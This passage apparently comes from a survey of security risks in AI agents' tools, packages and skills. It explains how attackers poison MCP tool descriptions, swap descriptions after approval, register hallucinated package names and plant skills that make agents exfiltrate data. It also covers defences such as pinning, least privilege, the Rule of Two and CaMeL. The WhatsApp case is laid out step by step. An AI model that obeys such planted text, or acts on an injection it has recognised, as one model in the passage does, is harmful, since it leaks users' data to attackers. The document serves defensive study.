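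Automated detectors caught very little. On the researchers' own tasks, none of the five tested flagged more than 4.25% of the descriptions. The paper presents that as the maximum, although its appendix reports 6.36% for one detector on the other set of tasks. Dai and colleagues also tried a prompt-injection detector, but dropped it because it also flagged every honest description. A tool description normally includes directions on when and how to use the tool, so even an honest one looks like an instruction.

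Human readers did no better. Twenty people recruited online ranked sets of six descriptions from 1, the most suspicious, to 6, the least. The attack's descriptions had an average rank of 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. Descriptions from two older attacks, which contained explicit commands, averaged 2.57 and 2.68. Twenty raters are too few to rule out a small difference, so the paper's conclusion that people cannot tell the attack's descriptions from honest ones is too strong. But the raters could compare six descriptions side by side, while a user approving a tool mid-task sees only one, which probably makes subtle manipulation harder to notice.

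In all three studies, the researchers placed the attacker's tool in the library themselves. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't work if nobody installs the tool. The 54% in the hotel example also assumes that the malicious tool is already in the library. The full risk to a company is that figure multiplied by the chance that the tool gets in, which none of the experiments measured. That chance may be tiny for a company that reviews each tool, but an agent that searches a public registry by itself may face no such review.

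### Names that the model invents

An agent can also request a tool or package that doesn't exist. When a coding agent writes an installation command, the model may generate the package's name rather than select it from a list of real packages. If nobody has published a package under that name, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. An attacker can exploit this otherwise harmless error by prompting models for code, collecting the nonexistent package names in their output, and registering a malicious package under one of them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

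*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models. According to the summary in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named and open models invented 21.7%, for a total of 205,474 distinct invented names.

Churilov ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages it named, based on a check against the live registries in November 2026. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An earlier version of the paper reported 127, partly because it counted some correct import statements as errors.

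*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models invent fewer packages, and that the invented names tend to be one-offs that an attacker would struggle to predict. Churilov's counts suggest that this is true of most invented names, but not of the ones that matter to an attacker. The 104 shared names make up about 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, yet they account for 42% of the times a model named a package that didn't exist. An attacker couldn't register all of them, because four belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can publish in, and PyPI refuses to register certain names.

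Few people seem to have taken the opportunity so far. Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or roughly 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov tested models that write code in a single response. An agent can also search a registry, run a command and react to the error, so its rate of harmful installations could be higher or lower. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) ran three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, through this whole loop and recorded which installation commands they carried out. With an ordinary skill in the context window, the rate of executed installations of invented packages stayed below 3.5%. With a skill whose text looked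 neutral but steered the model towards unfamiliar names, it rose to between 60.34% and 90.77%, depending on the agent.

### Invented skills and repository owners

Agents make more mistakes with skills than with packages. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for a suitable skill to twelve set-ups, eight of them agents, including Claude Code and Codex. They counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the skill registries or on GitHub. On average, 36.9% of the distinct names the eight agents gave were invented. Across all twelve set-ups, the share ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%.

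These percentages aren't comparable with Churilov's. Yuan and colleagues count each distinct name once, so a real skill that an agent recommends a hundred times counts the same as an invented one it recommends once. The chance that any one recommendation is fake could be quite different from these percentages. Skills are also a recent format, and most of the models had finished training before it existed.

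All but one of the set-ups had web search, but it didn't solve the problem. Many invented names include the name of a familiar product, such as a code editor or an ad blocker. A search finds plenty of pages about the product, but they don't show whether anyone has published a skill under the invented name. When Yuan and colleagues asked a model to judge whether names were real, it scored 51%, where guessing would give 50%. The same invented names also recurred across attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned its most frequent one in about eight of ten attempts.

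Sometimes a model gets only part of a real project's address wrong. A GitHub address includes the owner's name, which a coding assistant has to supply when people ask for a project by its name alone. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) registered wrong addresses that models tended to produce for a popular project. Commercial coding assistants fetched the researchers' copy in 7 to 20 of 20 runs, depending on the product. In a similar test with skills, three personal assistants fetched the wrong skill in 8 to 10 of 10 runs. The researchers had picked targets that models were likely to get wrong, so everyday requests would fail less often. For a new project with an obscure owner, though, the model may have to guess the address.

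An invented name can also spread from one agent to others. In January 2026, *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reported that 237 code repositories contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 machine-written skills in October 2025, and people copied those skills into their own projects without checking the command. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. The empty package then received one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible but hard to prove from download counts.

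### Checking that a name exists

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a list of real names. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, retrieving real skills from a registry before answering reduced the share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-protected agent named the right skill only about one time in six, mostly because it often gave no answer. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval lowered the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring package names as the model writes them.

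These methods reduce wasted installations, but they stop protecting against an attack once the attacker registers the invented name, which is when the attack becomes dangerous. The package then exists, so it passes any check that only tests for existence.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a better check for coding agents, which tend to follow a project's installation instructions without questioning the packages' names, sources or versions. Ordinary code intercepts each installation command and verifies all three before anything runs. A sentence planted in the context window can't make this code skip the check, because the code doesn't read the context as instructions. The same paper reports that models that had installed a malicious package could often recognise the problem when asked about it. A security prompt is therefore a useful addition, but the model did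 no better than guessing on invented skills, which is a reason not to depend on such a prompt.

### Allowlists and full addresses

An allowlist names the tools or packages an agent may use, and the program refuses everything else. If the agent invents a name, the request fails with an error, even if an attacker has registered that name. The list should record the exact server or publisher as well as the tool's name, since two servers can offer tools with the same name. Dai and colleagues warn that attackers can bypass or imitate entries on such lists, though they didn't test this.

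A short list also improves ordinary accuracy. Without any attack, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct tool 81.7% of the time from 10 tools, but only 62.5% of the time from 40. However, a short list doesn't protect the agent from a bad tool that somebody has already approved. The spoofing attack succeeded more often with fewer competitors, 90.07% of the time among five tools and 80.14% among twenty. An allowlist protects the agent only through the human review of each tool. Once a tool is approved, its description can influence the model's choice just as before.

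Explicit identifiers remove the need to choose. If a user pastes the full address of a GitHub project, the assistant doesn't have to guess the owner, and that guess is what the attack demonstrated by Spira and colleagues exploits. A developer can do the same for a class of tasks by writing code that always sends hotel bookings to one service. The model still extracts the dates and the city from the request, but a tool's description can't divert the booking to another service. This works for tasks that a company can foresee, but for other tasks a person or a program still has to find a tool that matches the request.

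### What a signature can settle

Yang and colleagues call the verified registry in their zero-trust design "deterministic capability binding". They say it would eliminate the problem of invented names.

The proposal combines two steps that differ in how far cryptography can help:

- From words to an identifier: "find a cheaper room" → a particular hotel tool.
- From an identifier to a file or service: that hotel tool → the publisher's key and the expected hash.

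Cryptography makes the second step as dependable as installing from a lockfile, but the first step remains a judgement about meaning. Someone can replace that judgement with a fixed table that maps requests to tools, and signatures can protect its entries, but the table won't cover requests that nobody foresaw. If a model chooses the tool for those requests, a persuasive description can influence the choice again.

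Whether the claim about invented names holds depends on who can register them. If a name isn't in the registry, it has no key and the lookup fails, but in an open registry an attacker can register the name and receive a valid key. Only a registry that vets its publishers would prevent this, and that is an allowlist maintained by someone else.

Suppose the attacker's hotel tool carries a valid signature from a company called Berlin Room Deals. The signature identifies the publisher, but it doesn't show that the tool finds cheap rooms or that the company is honest. Signatures do stop the attacker from posing as a well-known booking company, and they let an operator block everything else from a publisher whose tool turns out to be malicious. Yang and colleagues concede in their review of existing defences that allowlists and provenance records are "blind to the agent's semantic intent", and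 their own registry has the same limitation.

A company can reduce the remaining risk by writing the tool descriptions itself. The attacks in this section all search for a better description d_t, so the supplier would have no text left to optimise. Sneh and colleagues tested automatic rewording, which takes less work but was only partly effective. The reworded text was still based on the supplier's claims, and the defence left the tools' names unchanged even though names strongly affected the choice. A company would therefore have to assign its own names too. Writing names and descriptions for a dozen tools would take an afternoon, but doing so for a library of 9,650 is hardly possible.

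## What loads after a tool is chosen

Suppose the Berlin agent gets through the selection step safely and picks the hotel tool that the company intended. To use it, the agent depends on up to four kinds of outside material, any of which can be hostile:

- the tool's code, which runs on the company's computer or on the supplier's server
- the packages that the code installs, along with their own dependencies
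- the tool's description, which the model reads as text
- written instructions, such as a skill's SKILL.md file, which the model reads and may carry out

Hostile code and packages cause harm when a computer runs them, as they would in any other program. A hostile description or instruction file is text, so it causes harm only if the model acts on it.

### A tool that attacks without running

The model reads a tool's description before it chooses a tool, so a description can influence the agent even if the model never calls that tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this in April 2025. The security company connected an agent to two MCP servers, a trusted one for sending and reading WhatsApp messages and one that played the attacker. The attack worked as follows:

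1. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day. Its description says only that, and the user approves it.
2. The second time the server starts, it sends a different description for the same tool. The new text tells the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include earlier messages. The client doesn't tell the user that the description has changed.
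3. The user asks the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The model follows the planted text, and the trusted WhatsApp tool delivers the chat history to the attacker.

The agent never called the fact tool. Isolating the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the server only had to send a description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the attacker was the message's recipient.

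The user had to confirm the message before it went out, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The copied chat history was out of view to the right, and someone who approves dozens of such windows a day could easily miss it.

Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but the text needed more work. The company suggests that models may give more weight to tool descriptions than to tool results, partly because developers train them to rank their sources. If so, a tool description is a better place for an attacker's text than a web page. Two experiments are thin evidence for this difference in weight, and the company reports no success rate.

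### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports attack success rates measured in July 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli gave each agent an ordinary task, an honest server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a secret. They tested 18 models with 45 attacks, using eleven frameworks (libraries for building agents) and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface. Most of the attacks used the tool description, and the rest used other material from the server, such as tool results. Of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks.

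Those successes differ in seriousness. In 255 tests, or 2.8% of the total, the secret reached the researchers' collection server. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. Most of the remaining successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, dummies that sent nothing onward. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, so 2.8% probably underestimates how often data would leak. But 22.9% is too high, because it includes 290 cases in which the agent only read a planted file.

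The choice of model mattered most. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the twelve set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks inspected descriptions for attacks or compared them with earlier versions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its software rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model generated the request.

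The low rates for the newest Claude models show resistance to known attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli based the attacks on published techniques, used the same texts against every model and never revised them. In the browser tests, fixed texts also rarely succeeded against models that failed often once the attacker could adapt. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model's output identified the text as a prompt injection, but the model then made the harmful call anyway.

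Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length in descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. Six of those false alarms were descriptions that named another tool, for instance to recommend it for a different job. Some attacks escaped because their text was in another language or read like a company policy, and others because they weren't in the description.

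Obvious poisoning seems to be rare in the official MCP registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers listed there in August 2026 and found no tool descriptions with overt hidden instructions. The scan looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised attacks, as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner did. It also couldn't detect a server that later replaces a harmless description with a hostile one.

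### Same address, different behaviour

When a tool runs on the company's own computer, the company has the tool's files and can check their hashes. For a remote tool, the company has little more than an address and perhaps a saved description. Each call sends its arguments to that address, and the supplier's computer runs whatever code is installed there at the time. The supplier can replace that code or its packages without changing any file on the company's side, so the company's hashes still match.

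*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several things that can change after a review: the description, the address that handles requests, the code and its dependencies. The client receives the description, so it can detect a change there, but it cannot directly see the code or packages on a remote server.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers should notify subscribed clients when their set of tools changes. But an attacker who controls the server can withhold the notice. Even when a notice arrives, the protocol doesn't require the client to ask for the user's consent again, as *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out.

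Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems of this kind to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that host applications should guard against changed tools by reviewing tool calls, but the WhatsApp demonstration showed how little a review of individual calls may reveal. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks tested, replied that its library is meant to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Microsoft's position is reasonable when a user first connects, since connecting to a malicious server is much the same mistake as installing a malicious package. It is weaker afterwards, because even a user who vetted the server carefully has no protection if the supplier later changes it.

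Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry had changed silently, meaning that the server's description or destination changed while its name stayed the same. The remote addresses of 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious, and most were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. These counts leave out changes to the tool descriptions that models read, because the registry doesn't record those descriptions.

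A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly queried 59 real tools over eleven weeks, and 7 began responding differently even though their versions were pinned. The study doesn't present these changes as attacks. A pinned tool may, for example, get its answers from an online service that has changed.

ProbeID looks for such changes by recording a tool's responses to test queries when someone approves the tool. Later it repeats a secret selection of those queries and compares the answers. It can't detect a tool that gives the same answers while copying the user's data elsewhere. A hotel search would be hard to test because prices and vacancies change all the time, even when the tool doesn't. A comparison that ignored prices and vacancies would miss a supplier that had started to inflate its prices.

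### Flaws in skills by honest authors

Some agents load a skill in stages. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Codex first gives the model only a short summary of each skill. Codex adds the full instructions when the user names the skill or the program detects that the task calls for it. It also automatically installs certain dependencies a skill declares, so loading a skill can bring in other software.

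A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Li and colleagues searched ClawHub's 48,682 skills for unintentional flaws that someone else could exploit. They assumed that the attacker controls only content outside the skill that the agent reads, such as an email. For example, a travel skill tells the agent to run a command that includes a city name, and the attacker's email supplies code instead of the city name.

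The researchers scanned every skill automatically, then reviewed by hand all 3,428 cases flagged by their four main detectors. They looked for two kinds of flaw also found in ordinary packages and two specific to agents.

| Flaw | Origin | Skills flagged by the scan | Skills where review confirmed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with a publicly known vulnerability | Carried over from packages | 1,555 | 47 in which the agent's input can reach the vulnerable function |
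| Unsafe handling of input in the skill's own code | Carried over from packages | 848 | 315 |
| Risky installation command in SKILL.md | Specific to agents | 3,440 | About 910, estimated partly from samples |
| Password or key printed in the skill's output | Specific to agents | 2,511 | 22, and perhaps 125 more |

Ordinary documentation can also contain a risky installation command, but a person has to decide to type it. The model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill and may request the command itself. Only about 40 skills had such a command in their installation scripts, so a scanner limited to those scripts would miss most of the affected skills. A printed password is also more serious for an agent, because the output enters the context window and an attacker can try to extract it with a later injection.

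Vulnerable dependencies were common but seldom exploitable. They affected 49.6% of the skills whose dependencies the scan could resolve to exact versions. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. But a skill may never use the vulnerable part of a package, or even load the package. In an isolated environment, the researchers exploited 21 of 22 selected flaws in the skills' own code and none of the 14 selected in dependencies. They conclude that registries should fix flaws in a skill's own code first.

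The team then gave a live agent 200 of the skills flagged for unsafe code, along with content containing an attack. The attacker's code ran in 97 cases (48.5%), but it reached a flaw in the skill in only 10. In 95 of the 97, the agent had put the attacker's text, without protecting it, into a command for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell runs certain marked text inside a command before the command itself, so the attack took effect before the skill started.

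The fix in those cases lies mostly outside the skill. When the 97 successful attacks were repeated, 92 worked again with the same shell, but only 10 worked when the agent passed the arguments directly to the skill's program. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the 48.5% success rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the shell would treat the same text the same way whichever model wrote the command.

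### Packages inherited from other skills

A skill may also tell the agent to use another skill, which has its own dependencies. For instance, a travel skill might rely on a currency skill that installs three packages. Those packages are transitive dependencies of the travel skill, because it gets them through the currency skill without naming them itself.

*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) traced dependencies across 1.43 million skills. The study's program looks for dependencies in a skill's metadata, prose and scripts, then does the same for each skill it finds. About 9% of the skills depended on another skill, 15% on software packages and 22% on outside services. About 72% of the npm packages and 73% of the PyPI packages came in through a reused skill, so someone who read only the original skill would not have seen them.

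Ordinary tools for producing a bill of materials miss many of these links because they read manifests and lockfiles, but a skill may state a dependency in a sentence. Skills are also hard to identify by name, since 58.73% share their name with at least one other. Jia and colleagues use the repository and file path to tell them apart. They left doubtful matches out of the dependency graph, so the counts may miss some real links.

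Li and colleagues' results suggest that few of the known vulnerabilities in these inherited packages are exploitable through the agent. A malicious package, however, may run its code during installation, without any input from the agent.

### Harm split between instructions and code

Some malicious skills look harmless if a scanner examines their text and code separately. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill for editing PowerPoint presentations that sends the user's files to a stranger. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script uploads whatever file it receives to a server. The instruction is ordinary by itself, and many legitimate scripts also upload files.

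The researchers' scanner, published in October 2026, analyses both parts together:

1. A language model translates each instruction into simple statements from a fixed list, such as reading a file or sending data to an address. An instruction that involves no relevant action produces no statement.
2. The scanner combines these statements with the skill's code in one graph that shows where data can go.
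3. It labels the data by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and what someone could do with it. Fixed rules then flag dangerous paths, such as one from a private file to an unknown server.

The language model only translates, and the rules determine what gets flagged. In a check of 400 instructions from real skills, the translation was fully correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of them, depending on the model.

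On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious ones on average across five models, and 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. Its average accuracy of 85.6% was the highest of the eight methods compared, ahead of 83.1% for a scanner called A.I.G. That lead comes from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on which A.I.G did badly. On each of the other four, the two scanners were within two percentage points. The scanner's combined analysis was more consistent across models than A.I.G and needed about a quarter as much model-generated text, which matters to a registry scanning tens of thousands of skills.

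Zhao and colleagues then scanned 66,157 skills from ClawHub. The scanner flagged 2,473, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after running the flagged skills and reviewing the evidence by hand. About three quarters of the flagged skills were not confirmed, which is too many false alarms for a registry to remove skills automatically. The researchers reviewed only the flagged skills, so they don't know how many malicious ones the scanner missed.

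The harmful operation need not be anywhere in the skill, although all of the above assumes it is. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) showed that a skill consisting of ordinary-looking prose, with no malicious code, can lead a coding agent to write and run harmful code during a task. A scanner that checks the skill before installation has no malicious file to find, because the code doesn't exist until the agent writes it.

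In the most vulnerable set-ups, this attack leaked confidential data in 77.67% of cases and ran unauthorised commands in 67.33%. The two security tools tested flagged none of the original skills and at most a third of the versions that the researchers had revised to succeed more often. The tests began with the skill already installed and used mid-range models such as GPT-5.4 mini. Zhao and colleagues' scanner wasn't tested, but it might do better because it also turns prose into operations. It would have less to translate if the prose described only a general aim and left the steps to the agent.

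### Applying build-time checks to tools and skills

Developers can extend pinning, signing and bills of materials to tools and skills. They can also add re-approval on change, in which the client saves a hash of what the user approved and asks for approval again if the hash of a later version differs. The table shows what each check can do about the four kinds of hostile material.

| Hostile material | Pinning | Signing | Bill of materials | Re-approval on change |
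|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool code | Catches changed local files. Misses code that was malicious from the start and any change on a remote server. | Catches files from the wrong publisher. Misses malicious releases from the right one. | Helps find copies of a version known to be bad. Misses unknown malware and, usually, a remote server's code. | Catches new local versions, if the reviewer spots the problem. Misses remote changes behind the same description. |
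| Installed packages | Catches substituted packages if the lockfile covers all of them. Keeps old vulnerable versions in place. | Catches tampering after release. Misses a bad package that the publisher included and signed. | Catches listed packages with known flaws. Misses packages named only in prose or inherited from another skill, unless the tool looks for them. | Catches changes to the lockfile. Misses packages that the agent installs without one. |
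| Tool description | Catches every edit after approval. Misses text that was hostile when approved. | Catches edits by outsiders. Misses edits by the supplier. | Can record which text was in use, if it includes descriptions. Doesn't judge the text. | Catches edits that the user can see and understand. Misses hostile text in the first version. |
| Written instructions | Catches edits to a skill's files. Misses hostile original text and instructions that arrive from a server during a task. | Catches files from the wrong publisher. Misses hostile text from the right one. | Catches known bad skills if it lists them. Often omits files without code, and can't list code that the agent has yet to write. | Catches edits to the text. Misses harmful code that the agent writes from unchanged text. |

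Pinning would have stopped the WhatsApp attack at its second step, because the new description would have had a different hash. The client would have had to keep the hash between sessions, since the description changed when the server restarted. Pinning takes little effort, and Shaikh and Montaruli recommend it, so there is little reason to leave it out. For skills, pinning covers only the installed files. It does not cover instructions that an MCP server sends in the middle of a task, which *SkillGate* (2026) describes.

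Pinning can also keep a vulnerable version in use. Li and colleagues found 1,350 places where a skill pinned a Python package to an exact version with a known vulnerability. Five skill authors were responsible for 85.8% of them, because they had included lists of every package on a computer. Six months after the first scan, skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of the cases that the researchers could recheck. Pinned versions therefore need regular updates, with a new review each time.

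The main weakness of signing is that a malicious or compromised publisher can sign harmful code. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that extracted text from documents but also kept data from earlier calls and hid it in its next request to a text-recognition service. The signature covered this hidden routine along with the rest of the release. A security program from Meta blocked direct transfers to unapproved addresses but missed this leak in every trial, because the tool was allowed to use that service.

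*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate bill of materials for each agent run, recording which skills were available and which skills and versions the agent used. If the Berlin agent booked through a skill that later turned out to be malicious, the company could use these records to find the affected bookings. A list of installed skills would show only that the agent could have used the malicious skill.

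How well re-approval works depends on how often tools change and how carefully people read the requests. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of MCP servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed and another 22.1% were gone. But changes cluster on a few servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the official registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6% of servers rewrote their descriptions and that the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). Most users might therefore see few requests, while users of the servers that change most would see so many that they might stop reading them.

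A client can make these requests easier to judge by showing exactly what text has changed, including invisible characters. In the WhatsApp case, the user would have seen a long passage about sending messages added to a tool for random facts, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than a phone number and a greeting.

None of the four checks can verify code that runs on a remote server, because the client never receives it. A company can avoid part of this problem by running a pinned copy of the tool on its own computers, if the supplier offers one. For the hotel tool, the company would then control the code that handles its employees' names and card details. The local copy would still have to get room and price data from the supplier, and the four checks don't cover that data.

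## What a tool call can do, and how to limit it

A genuine tool, called with valid credentials, can still do what an attacker wants. The Berlin agent's hotel tool may come from the right supplier and run unaltered code, yet a sentence in the blog post may lead the agent to book a suite for a month. The last step in Yang and colleagues' model of tool use is

Invoke(tool, arguments, credentials) → (output, side effects),

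where the credentials stand for everything the call can reach, such as accounts, files and a company card. Side effects are the changes that remain afterwards, for instance a charge on that card. If the tool is sound, an attacker can still exploit the credentials or the arguments.

Credentials become a problem when they carry more authority than the task needs. If an agent's task is to book one room but its login can cancel any employee's booking, planted text can make it cancel a whole department's. An attacker who manipulates the arguments of a tool call doesn't need the agent to have excess authority. The agent makes the payment that the employee asked for, with a login that is allowed to make such payments, but takes the account number from the blog post. Yang and colleagues compare this to server-side request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider gives a trusted web server an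 address to fetch, and the server reaches machines that the outsider could not.

A login with fewer permissions prevents the mass cancellation. It does less to prevent a payment to the wrong account number, because a payment tool must be able to send money.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In both cases the agent is a confused deputy, tricked into using its authority for somebody who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed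 it to overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, rather than to any single line of its code. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

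The Berlin agent acts for the employee with the company's card while reading text written by strangers. When it pays the account named in the post, it uses the company's authority for the blogger's purpose. In one respect its position is worse than that of the compiler at Tymshare, where the file name was a separate value and a better operating system could have attached a permission to it. The agent's context window holds the blogger's words and the employee's request as one sequence, and the model's output includes no record of which one produced it. The strongest defences below keep that record outside the model.

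### Less authority, for less time

All of these defences are designed on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and the adaptive tests on models alone give good reason to expect that. In its August 2026 list, OWASP tells developers to design systems on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP also moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in that list and attributes it to unneeded functions, permissions and autonomy. OpenAI likewise advises enterprises to use authorisation controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

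Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The Berlin agent might be able to read hotel prices and make one booking, for one named employee, up to €600. It would have no access to other people's bookings or personnel files. Ordinary code has to enforce the €600 limit, because a limit written in the prompt is only more text, which the model may not follow. To set such limits, David C suggests imagining that the attacker can call the agent's tools directly and asking what the worst result would be. This doesn't require estimating how often injections work.

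Agents often hold broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks don't fail halfway. The company could instead issue a token that covers one booking and expires after fifteen minutes, or a card number that works at one hotel for one amount. Expiry mainly helps against token theft. An injection acts during the task, while the token is still valid, so limits on what the token can buy matter more there than its lifetime.

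The surrounding program can also add the credential after the model has chosen the arguments, so the secret never enters the context window and the model can't leak it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a tool called nono that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and has the operating system block access to sensitive files. The model can't override either restriction.

Narrow permissions also make failed attacks visible. David C advises logging failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts before one succeeds. A series of refused payments may be the first sign of an attack, but only if the agent's permissions are narrow enough to block them.

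### Asking a person first

A person can approve each consequential call before it runs, but this check can fail. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved a message whose harmful part was out of view. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who constantly see such requests start saying yes to everything. Even experts make mistakes, and Willison points to Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

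*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that approval also brings back a human judgment that an attacker can target. If the model writes the explanation that the user sees, the planted text that produced the call may also produce a convincing reason for it. An approval window should therefore show the actual arguments and the source of each one. It should also appear rarely, for a payment to an unfamiliar account but not for every search, so the program needs a way to identify unusual calls.

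### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, offers a simple test for when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent should not run on its own if it needs to read text an attacker could have planted, access something valuable, and send that out or act on it. The worst attacks depend on all three abilities, so a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developers need some other reliable check.

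The Berlin agent has all three properties, since it reads the web, holds passport and card details, and makes bookings. Meta discusses a similar travel assistant and restricts [C] by having a person confirm every reservation or deposit and by letting the agent open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. The agent may not open addresses it composed itself, because they could carry a passport number to whoever runs the site.

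An agent's configuration may also change partway through a task. For example, the agent could research hotels on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. Planted text may still be in the context window, but the agent can no longer send the files' contents out.

The rule's main advantage is that developers can apply it from a list of tools before they deploy anything. It is coarse, though, because one untrusted page gives the whole session property [A], even if the page has no influence on the next call. An agent that follows the rule can still post spam without having private data, or mislead its user without being able to act, and Meta excludes both problems from the rule's scope. Meta also concedes that users may confirm warnings blindly and that the rule suits background work badly, because nobody is there to approve actions. Asking for a single confirmation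 is reasonable when an agent makes one hotel booking per trip.

### CaMeL: the plan comes before the reading

Information-flow control works on individual pieces of data. It labels data by origin and blocks actions that data with a given label may not influence. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies this to agents in five steps:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has read no web page or email.
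2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. It calls the tools and stores their results in variables, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes that text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
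5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the arguments and their labels. It allows the call or denies it, and the system can ask the user about a doubtful one.

The first three steps follow the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. They stop planted text from adding a tool call, because the privileged model finishes the plan before anything reads the text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

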